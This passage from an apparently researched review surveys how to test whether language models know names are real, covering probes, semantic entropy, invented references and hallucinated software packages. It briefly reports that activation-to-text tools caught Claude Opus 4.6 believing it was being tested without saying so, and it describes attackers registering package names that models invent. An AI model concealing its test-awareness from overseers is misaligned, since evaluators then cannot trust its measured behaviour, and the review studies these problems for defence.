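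**How training can weaken the distinction.** The study's main purpose was to test ways of giving a model new beliefs for safety research. The usual method trains a finished chat model on invented documents, in this case about a company called Nexus Research and its AI system. The training also made Qwen more likely to treat unrelated things as real. Its average score rose from 1 to 55 per cent for Harry Potter and from 3 to 53 per cent for the Tyrell Corporation in the film *Blade Runner*.

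*Grafting* did less damage. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents, then added the resulting change in weights to the chat model. Harry Potter then scored 25 per cent and the Tyrell Corporation 18 per cent. The gap between real and made-up entities, originally 87 points, fell to 70 with grafting and to 31 with the usual method. A tester should therefore repeat a test of names after any further training, even if the new text never mentions those names.

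This damage looked different on the probe than on the question. Qwen's scores for made-up entities rose steeply on the question, while those for real ones hardly changed. On the probe, the usual method mostly lowered the scores of real entities, from 76 to 60 per cent, and raised those of made-up ones only from 45 to 50. The probe and the question therefore can't both be straightforward measures of how strongly the model believes that something exists.

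### What else a probe might be measuring

A probe could separate the real names from the invented ones by spelling alone. "Xelytic Reasoner" and "Brindlemoor" look unusual, while the real entities in the same test are among the best-known things in the world, and the set contains no obscure real names that would reveal the problem. Ferrando and colleagues' design is stronger here because both of their groups contain real names. Pairs such as *12 Angry Men* and *20 Angry Men* also make length an unlikely explanation, though a few chosen examples can't rule it out. A tester should compare the probe's AUROC with that of a classifier that uses only surface features, like the one suggested for checking the two sets of names.

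A model usually knows more about famous things, so a latent that seems to track knowledge may only track how often a name appeared in training. Comparing names of similar fame can test for this, as with the ratings of bacteria. Among films with similar page views, a latent that tracks the model's knowledge should be more active on the films the model can state facts about.

Famous fictional entities help test whether a probe detects existence or familiarity. A probe that detects existence should reject Sherlock Holmes as readily as the invented name Caldrin Opley. In the grafted versions of Llama, before any further training, the probe separated real entities from made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but from famous fictional ones with an AUROC of only 0.74. It seems to have responded partly to familiarity, although it was trained on true and false statements, not on names.

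**The form of the prompt.** Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings and kept the seven that separated real entities from unreal ones well enough in both models. "Is Narnia real or imaginary? It is" worked very well, but in an earlier version of the test, "In truth, Narnia is", followed by "real" or "not real", produced no separation. The large gaps in the table therefore come from wordings that were selected for producing them.

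The scores are also based only on the two answer options, which together typically had less than 5 per cent of the total probability for most of the chosen wordings. To check whether this mattered, the researchers sampled full replies and had another model judge whether each one treated the entity as real. The averages from the two methods correlated at 0.97 across models, training stages and kinds of entity. This is good evidence for the question scores but doesn't validate the probe.

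The prompt also affects how well probes work. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A tester who trains a probe on bare names should therefore also test it on names inside questions.

A probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the answer, so probing alone doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, is better evidence, but the additions are often very large. Ferrando and colleagues added a direction at about twice the overall size of the activations in those layers, which could cause refusals in a way that never happens in normal use. They compared the results with those for ten randomly chosen latents, which helps to show whether any large addition would do the same. Removing the "unknown" direction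 is more convincing because it takes something away from the model's normal processing. Refusals fell sharply when they did this, so the smaller Gemma model probably uses this direction when it refuses.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer method that aims to describe whatever the activations contain. They start with two copies of a model. One learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

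In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. For a name, such a description might distinguish "a strike the model has read about" from "a phrase that sounds like a strike", without a probe trained for that distinction.

However, the training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activations accurately, and a description could do that even if it includes a false detail. The descriptions also come from a language model, so they may be fluent and wrong for the same reasons as any other answer.

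Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more effort into tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a reader to check. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Anyone using them on names should first test them on a mix of real and invented names and count how often the descriptions are wrong.

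## Recognising a name without knowing the facts

When small Polish language models described Robert Lewandowski and other famous athletes, they often identified the person correctly but added titles the athlete had never won. A model can recognise a name and still give a wrong answer about it, so testers need separate tests for recognition and facts.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran both on the same names. He used four versions of the Polish-language model Bielik, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones like "Roman Lewandowicz". Each model therefore received 504 questions in Polish, either "Who is X?" or, for cities, "What is X?", with a request for a one-sentence answer.

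### Measuring how concentrated the activity is

Brzezinka expected a familiar name to produce strong activity in a few neurons and an unfamiliar one to spread activity over many. (A neuron here is one position in a layer's list of activations.) He read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and calculated each neuron's share of the total:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

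The *inverse participation ratio*, Σ pᵢ², is the sum of the squares of these shares, and it is high when a few neurons dominate. One divided by this ratio is the effective number of active neurons.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, with activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first neuron has a share of 0.75 and each of the others has about 0.083. The ratio is about 0.58, and the effective number of active neurons is about 1.7. If all four activations were equal, the ratio would be 0.25 and the effective number would be 4.

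He also calculated the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which rises as the activity spreads out. Neither calculation needs labelled names, but he did need labels to find the layer where each worked best.

The table shows his results for athletes. The AUROCs are for whichever of the two measures did better.

| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, famous against invented | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
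| AUROC, famous against obscure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, obscure against invented | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Famous athletes with all five answers right, strict judge | 0 of 42 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| All five right, lenient judge | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |
| At least three of five right, lenient judge | 19 | 36 | 34 | 41 |

Across the four kinds of name, the AUROC was 0.95 to 1.00 for famous against invented names and 0.96 to 1.00 for famous against obscure ones. Choosing the best of many layers inflates such figures, so Brzezinka shuffled the labels 10,000 times and repeated the selection each time. Only 5 per cent of the shuffles gave an AUROC above about 0.70 to 0.72. When he chose the layer using half the athletes and tested it on the other half, the AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97.

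He also limited extreme activations, because a few neurons are very active whatever the input. Of the four limits he tried on the smallest model, he used the one that scored best (0.94, against 0.89 to 0.91 for the others), so the exact scores are slightly inflated.

The invented athletes' names were a little longer than the famous ones. Token count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on how the model splits words. For writers and musicians, token count was no better than chance, but the activity measures still reached 0.95 to 0.98, so name length can't explain those results.

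A probe trained on one kind of name usually worked on the others, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. Only the city questions used the form "What is X?", so Brzezinka repeated the test on cities and writers with "What do you know about X?" for both. A probe trained on writers then separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models. One trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so the wording explains much, but not all, of the poor transfer.

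### Fame or existence

The measure did much worse at separating obscure names from invented ones, which is the comparison that matters most for telling real names from inventions. The smallest model's 0.70 is about what shuffled labels could produce. The larger models did better, but some of their advantage may come from the spelling of the invented names. Brzezinka concludes that the measure detects familiarity and warns against using it to tell an obscure name from a nonexistent one. The "unknown" latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma has the same limitation, because it responds to both kinds of name.

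His tests of the same Polish names on two versions of Google's Gemma 4 support this reading. Many of the athletes and musicians are famous mainly in Poland, and for those two groups the AUROC for famous against invented names fell to between 0.66 and 0.87. Since the names had not changed, the signal must depend partly on what each model has learned.

### The right person with the wrong facts

To test whether the models knew the facts, Brzezinka collected five answers from each Bielik model about every athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the answers about the famous ones. The activity measure was close to its maximum even in the smallest model, but the number of athletes described correctly rose steeply with model size.

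The strict count is harsh because it required five correct answers out of five, and the judge made no allowance for answers cut off at the 64-token limit. The 11-billion model got all five right for 19 of the 42 athletes, which is about what we would expect from a model that was right 85 per cent of the time about every athlete, independently on each attempt (0.85⁵ × 42). The lenient judge accepted omissions and cut-off sentences but still rejected invented major achievements, and it found at least three good answers from the largest model for 41 of the 42 athletes.

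So for the largest model, the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts depends heavily on how strictly its answers are marked, but this isn't true of the smallest model. Even under the most lenient marking, the smallest model described fewer than half of the famous athletes correctly, although its activations separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95.

The activity measure also didn't reliably predict which famous athletes a model would get wrong. In the 11-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word of the answer. A trained probe reached 0.93, but the wrong-answer group had only nine athletes, and probes on the other models gave inconsistent results.

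The Bielik models refused only twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The request for a single sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. Given the same questions, Gemma 4 12B refused on all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. It refused more obscure athletes than invented ones, so its refusals also seem to depend on how familiar the name is. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a default-refusal circuit that connects unfamiliarity with refusal, a connection the Bielik models may never have learned.

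These refusal rates should not be applied to the leading models of 2026, because the Bielik models are small, the questions were all in Polish, and Brzezinka tested answers only for athletes. Claude models also did all the judging, so a gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could have affected every count.

### Semantic entropy

A tester who can't see a model's activations can use semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With p(C) as the share of answers in group C, the simplest version is

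SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

Suppose a tester asks five times where the invented Dock Hill miners' strike took place and gets these answers:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| Colorado | Colorado |
| It took place in Colorado | Colorado |
| The strike was in the US state of Colorado | Colorado |
| Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania |
| It happened in West Virginia | West Virginia |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or about 1.37. It would be 0 if all five answers had named Colorado, and 2.32, the maximum for five answers, if each had named a different state. Treating every wording as a separate answer would also give 2.32, which would hide the partial agreement on Colorado.

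Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers per question. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that doesn't group by meaning and 0.70 for the model's own true-or-false judgement. But the grouping can go wrong, as when one answer gave a television service's launch date as "in 1998", two others gave "on 1 October 1998", and the method treated this as disagreement.

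Agreement between attempts doesn't show that an answer is true. The method is designed to catch errors that change from one attempt to the next, but some errors stay the same. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that about 12 per cent of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical in all ten attempts. Five answers of "Colorado" would get a perfect consistency score even though the strike never happened.

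Brzezinka calculated semantic entropy from the five answers about each athlete. It separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, well below that of the activity measure. It was also misleading about which names were real, because in all four models, answers about invented athletes agreed with one another more than answers about obscure real athletes did. In the largest model, average semantic entropy was 0.97 for invented names, 1.29 for obscure ones and 0.26 for famous ones. The models may make the same default guess each time they are asked about a typical-looking invented name.

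He reports that semantic entropy did better than the activity measure at predicting which answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 for the three larger models. However, those figures cover all 126 athletes, whereas the activity measure's poor results cover only the 42 famous ones. The largest model got 19 famous athletes fully right. If every other athlete counts as wrong, that leaves 23 famous athletes and 84 obscure or invented ones. A measure that separated famous athletes from the rest at 0.97, and was no better than chance among the famous ones, would then score

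(84 × 0.97 + 23 × 0.5) / 107 ≈ 0.87

The activity measure might therefore have done just as well on all 126 athletes. Researchers would need to compare the two measures on the same names to show that semantic entropy is better at detecting wrong facts.

### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one, as when Qwen2.5-72B failed to produce "unilateralism". In that experiment, Xia and colleagues tested six models on 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions, reworded so they didn't match any dictionary entry. In 21 attempts, the models never produced 15 to 29 per cent of the English words and 57 to 72 per cent of the Chinese ones.

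A model can choose a word from four options by inference, so Xia and colleagues relied more on hints. The table shows how often models produced the missing word in 20 more attempts.

| After 21 failed attempts | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

A first letter could help merely by showing which of several suitable words the tester wanted. To test this, three people checked the English failures by hand and confirmed 330 definitions that fitted only one word. Giving the correct first letter still raised the success rate on those by 50.5 percentage points.

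Xia and colleagues also gave four of the models the first letters of other words. When the letter came from a real English word that didn't quite fit the definition, the models produced that word 14 to 21 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 73 per cent for the right word. When the letter came from an invented word, they never produced that word in 1,600 English trials. So the hint helps models produce words they have learned, whether they remember the word or search for one that fits both the definition and the letter.

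Stricter tests weakened the finding that models could recognise most of the words they failed to produce. Xia and colleagues gave the same four models harder wrong options and required them to define the word correctly. Among words the models failed to produce, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese.

The models' own reports were little help in telling the failures apart. Tip-of-the-tongue reports were about as likely for words a model couldn't recognise as for words it could. Stated confidence barely predicted whether a model would fail to produce a word (AUROC 0.50 to 0.59). The spread of its 20 sampled answers predicted this much better (0.73 to 0.81). This gives testers a reason to compare several answers instead of relying on stated confidence.

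It is unclear whether hints would recover facts about people and places. Xia and colleagues tried the same hint on 300 facts about capitals, chemical elements and multiplication, and it recovered only 2.0 per cent of the failures that models could recognise. But 90 of the 300 facts were multiplication problems, and each model failed on about 100 facts, so most of the failures may have been multiplication problems, where a first digit is little help.

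Better evidence about real-world facts comes from Calderon and colleagues, who asked about each fact in both directions, as with Oasis and the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 correctly answered 83 per cent of questions about facts it had encoded when they followed the direction of the original text, but only 74 per cent when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for the models. By writing out their reasoning, the models trained to reason also recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they couldn't state directly, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of facts they hadn't encoded.

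Other work has found traces of the right answer in models that are giving a wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where each settled on an answer. In 16 to 47 per cent of hallucinations, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models answered correctly under a direct prompt and put them in other settings that sometimes led to errors. The models were confidently wrong in 9 to 43 per cent of cases. A model can therefore give a wrong answer consistently and confidently even when it holds the right fact.

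### A procedure for one name

A tester who wants to know what a model has stored about a little-known composer can combine the tests above as follows, with web search switched off and a new conversation for every question.

1. Ask whether the name belongs to a real composer. Ask the same about five invented composers and five obscure real ones with similar names. A "yes" means little if the invented composers get one too.
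2. Ask for four attributes separately, such as the composer's birthplace, main teacher, longest-held post and first published work. Ask about each one five times, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
3. Group the answers to each question by meaning and see how well they agree. Do the same for the comparison names.
4. Check at least one answer that nobody could have guessed against a reliable outside source. The title of a minor work is suitable, but a nationality isn't.

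With the first question also asked five times, each name needs 25 short conversations, or 275 for all eleven.

Asking about several attributes is important because, as Li and Shi point out, a model may know one fact about an entity but fail a question about another. Whole biographies are difficult to compare, since one version may describe the composer's family and the next the composer's career. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by splitting GPT-4's biographies into single claims and writing questions about each. Using separate conversations also stops the model from adjusting later answers to fit an earlier guess.

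Each question should say what kind of thing the name refers to. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names with more than one meaning, such as Apple and Boeing. The models could describe both meanings when asked, but they chose the right one for only 80 per cent of questions that didn't specify which was meant. Stating the kind of entity raised this to 90.5 per cent. Even then, one model answered a question about "a person Boeing" by saying that Boeing was a company.

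The tester shouldn't ask the model to confirm its own answers. Sedova and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that same date as the correct one.

The comparison names help distinguish knowledge from consistent guessing. If the model gives Warsaw as the composer's birthplace five times out of five, but does the same for invented composers with Polish surnames, it is probably guessing from the name. If it names the same teacher for the composer every time, but a different one each time it is asked about an invented composer, it is more likely to have learned something about the composer.

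| Is the name real? | Attribute answers | Checked fact | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Agree | Right | The model has stored at least that fact |
| Yes | Agree | Wrong | It learned an error, or makes the same guess each time |
| Yes | Vary | Wrong | It recognises the name or finds it plausible, but can't state the facts |
| No | Agree | Right | It has stored the fact but denies knowing the name |
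| No | Vary, or "unknown" | Wrong or missing | There is no sign of stored knowledge |

When the answers vary, the tester can ask again and let the model reason first, or offer the right answer among three plausible wrong ones. If the model succeeds repeatedly, with the options in different orders, that would suggest it holds the fact but has trouble recalling it.

The list of works may be wrong even if the answer about the composer's teacher is correct. The Bielik models' answers likewise identified Lewandowski correctly but gave him a title he never won, so each important fact needs to be checked separately.

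## Checking names that the model itself produces

In most of the tests so far, somebody else supplied the name. In ordinary use, the model often supplies it, as a reference to read, an article title or a software package to install, and the user has to work out whether it is real. This is harder because the model produces names that are likely at that point in the text, so they tend to look plausible whether or not they are real.

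*We Have a Package for You!* (2024), a study of models that write code, shows that a highly probable name may still be invented. According to the study's *USENIX Package Hallucination Poster*, 19.4 per cent of the packages the models named did not exist, and the invented name was often the most probable continuation.

Kalai and colleagues argue that judging an answer is easier than writing a valid one, so a model might be able to identify a name it invented when asked about it afterwards. Anyone can ask a follow-up question, whereas using probes to flag invented names during writing requires access to the model's weights.

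### Direct and indirect queries

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of follow-up question in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked six models for five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each one's labels matched the Bing results for at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 47 per cent for GPT-4 to 77 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

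The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. In a *direct query*, they asked whether the reference exists, as in "Is there a paper entitled 'Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey'?" The model answered ten times, and the score was the share of answers that contained "yes". Agrawal and colleagues tried three wordings, two of which mentioned that a language model or an assistant had produced the reference.

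An *indirect query* asks the model who wrote a paper, in three separate sessions. The model then compares each pair of author lists and rates their overlap from 0 to 100 per cent. For one survey, one answer named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and another named Mark Braverman and three other people. The model rated their overlap at 0. If two of the three answers had matched and the third had shared no names with them, the ratings would have been 100, 0 and 0 per cent, for an average score of 33.

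The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details instead of a yes or no. Semantic entropy also relies on disagreement between answers, but here the tester asks about something the model has already written.

On GPT-4, the indirect query separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct query reached 0.89. The indirect query did better than the direct ones on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Averaging the direct and indirect scores worked best for every model, though no method was effective on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

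Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores for 60 of GPT-4's titles. Of the 30 real ones, 19 got the maximum score, and of the 30 that Bing had marked as invented, 26 scored 0. One exception was the invented title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which GPT-4 credited all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Naming the same authors each time is therefore weak evidence that a title is real when it closely resembles a famous one. Two real titles scored 0, since a model can store a title without storing its authors.

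### Repeating the question with newer models

Newer models are often better at identifying a real paper than at naming its authors. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. In 55 per cent of replies, the title matched no paper that the researchers could find. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, but it declined to answer 52 per cent of the time. Of the references it did give, 21 per cent were invented.

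When a reply named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97 per cent of the time, but the author list was right only 52 per cent of the time. When the list was wrong, the model usually got the first author right and made up the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each identified real papers in about 77 per cent of replies, but Sonnet named the authors correctly for 29 per cent of those papers and Opus for 79 per cent.

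Comparing full author lists in an indirect query could therefore make many real papers look invented. Comparing only first authors would probably be safer, though Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the made-up co-authors change from one reply to the next.

Another check is to repeat the request and see whether the same reference comes back. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) sent each request three times to ten models. Of the references that a model gave in at least two runs, 89 per cent matched a database record, compared with 29 per cent of those it gave only once. Titles given by three or more models also matched more often than titles given by only one (96 per cent compared with 17 per cent).

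This check favours famous works. The real papers that the models named typically had several hundred citations or more, while a typical paper in the same fields has 50 to 100. An obscure real paper may turn up only once, as an invented one does.

Agreement is less reassuring for software package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected about 200,000 coding answers from five models and found 104 package names that all five had invented. The earlier poster also reports that invented package names often reappear when the request is repeated. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from shared training text, or extended the same naming conventions too far. Package names are also short, so two invented ones have less room to differ than two long article titles.

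### Requests for software that does not exist

The poster also describes models as good at detecting packages they have invented, but they do much worse when a request assumes the package exists.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy as written. Some named software that doesn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The models produced ungrounded answers, usually code, 54 per cent of the time and refused 31 per cent. The rest were sound answers, such as code that corrected a misspelt package name. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies to similar requests that did have a solution.

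One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

The table shows the percentage of replies that were hallucinations, by model size. The last column is a subset of the one before it.

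| Parameters | Theoretically impossible tasks | Plausible but non-existent software | Non-existent npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Larger models were much better at rejecting impossible tasks but only somewhat better at rejecting invented software. A model can work out that a task contradicts a known theorem, but it cannot tell from a well-formed package name whether the package exists. Names that looked wrong fooled models far less often, and misspelt real names did so only 14 per cent of the time.

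When models with lower hallucination rates did hallucinate, their replies more often included a warning. A reply might say that a package may not exist, for example, and then give code that uses it. Such replies made up 29 per cent of hallucinations from the three models with the lowest rates, and 4 per cent of those from CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, which had the highest. They were also more common as a share of all 270 requests, at roughly 8 per cent compared with 3 or 4 per cent.

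Dasu and colleagues infer that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. The evidence is modest. The correlation across all 17 models was −0.46, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06), and the judge's labels for this kind of behaviour matched human labels only 67 per cent of the time. Even so, a user who sees a warning about a name should check it before running the code.

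*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a coding model that runs on a user's own computer. When asked for ten invented packages, the model used only one of the requested names, though for three others it gave a similar name that the study also treated as hallucinated or suspicious. Ten requests are too few to outweigh the larger study. But Dasu and colleagues tested no closed models, and the hallucination rate they measured varied by 21 percentage points depending on the phrasing, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial models either.

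### Invented references in published papers

Some invented references survive into finished papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mainly in social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). They looked for titles that don't exist:

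1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of papers. This matched 95.1 per cent of the references.
2. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33 per cent unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54 per cent.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

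Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, because of formatting errors or sources that no database covers. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as hallucinations. If the unmatched share rose from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, they would estimate that 0.4 per cent of references were invented. The method estimates a rate for a whole collection but doesn't identify which references were invented.

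The unmatched share rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. It was still rising in August 2025, the month the table's estimates cover.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections contain 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend continued to December. In most of the affected papers, only a small proportion of the references were invented. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85 per cent of those references were still there after peer review.

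Language models are probably the main cause of the rise in the unmatched share, since its timing fits their spread and branches of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44). A change in what researchers cite could also raise the share. The total may well be too low, because in the last step the researchers accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently, so an invented title that enough authors had copied would count as real.

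### Checking a name by search

Someone who needs to check a single name can follow three steps:

1. Search for the exact name in a suitable register, such as PubMed or Crossref for an article, PyPI or npm for a package, and Wikipedia itself for a Wikipedia title.
2. If nothing turns up, search for near matches.
3. Open the item and check that it contains what the model claimed.

An exact search should confirm that a citation's title and identifier lead to the same item, because a working identifier can belong to a different paper. Topaz and colleagues saw a model give the exact title of a real study of heart disease and fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

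For packages, Churilov used two separate lookups per registry and repeated them at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups returned "not found", and treated server errors as "unknown". He also compared dates, because if somebody created a package after the model named it, the name was still an invention at the time.

Python code can also refer to a package by a different name from the one in the registry. For example, programmers install "opencv-python" but write "import cv2". Earlier versions of Churilov's study did not account for this, and 26 of the names they counted as invented by all five models were correct import names. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

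**Near matches.** Naser scored each candidate from 0 to 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title's share depends on how many of the different words in the two titles appear in both. GPT-4's *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and the real *Introduction to Operations Research* have seven different words between them and four in common. If the authors and year also matched, the score would be

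60 × 4/7 + 20 + 20 ≈ 74

Naser called a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and 65 to 79 a probable one, so this invented title would count as probably real. But when another model searched the web for 75 probable matches, it classified 71 of them as genuine. Counting probable matches as real, as well as confirmed ones, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate from 57 per cent to 23 per cent. Naser's figures for repeated references use the stricter cut-off of 80, so they understate how many of the one-off references were real.

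Topaz and colleagues required a title similarity of at least 0.90, so that correct authors could not make up for a wrong title, and then inspected every candidate by hand. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) uses the same title threshold and also requires the first author's surname to match exactly.

A model can give a real name but describe it wrongly. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, one model recommended the package "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but pywfm is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. Zhao and colleagues consider citations of real papers that don't support the claim more common than invented titles and harder to detect. To check such a citation, the reader has to open the paper and find the relevant passage.

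### What a search cannot settle

A missing record does not prove that a name is invented. Naser's second model searched the web for 75 references that had no good match and found 8. Agrawal and colleagues searched by hand for *Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy*, a GPT-4 title that Bing had marked as invented, and found a title with exactly the same words. Databases may also list a preprint only under its published version, or not yet include a recent paper. For these reasons, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) follows a failed database lookup with a web search.

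The problem is worst for obscure items with no page online, such as a parish history or an old thesis. Suppose a model gives 100 references on a village, half of them real, and the register lists 70 per cent of the real ones. A search finds 35 references and misses 65, but nearly a quarter of those it misses (15) are real. It is better to record such names as "unresolved" than as "invented". In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) classed 36 to 61 per cent of the citations they checked as unresolved, and an audit of 100 citations suggested that many of the unresolved ones were fabricated.

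Finding a name online doesn't prove that it is real, because people copy false names into real pages. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that other papers cite but that lead to no actual publication. A reader should look for the work itself, on a publisher's site or in a library, and disregard entries that consist only of citations. If a name was mentioned before late 2022, a chatbot probably didn't invent it, though people made mistakes in references long before then.

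Someone can make an invented software package name real by registering it. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending a non-existent package called "huggingface-cli", so he published a harmless one under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) warns that attackers can do the same with harmful code, and that a registry lookup will then show that the package exists.

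Registering package names that models have invented seems to be uncommon so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware. Before installing an unfamiliar package, a user should therefore check who published it, when, and what it does.
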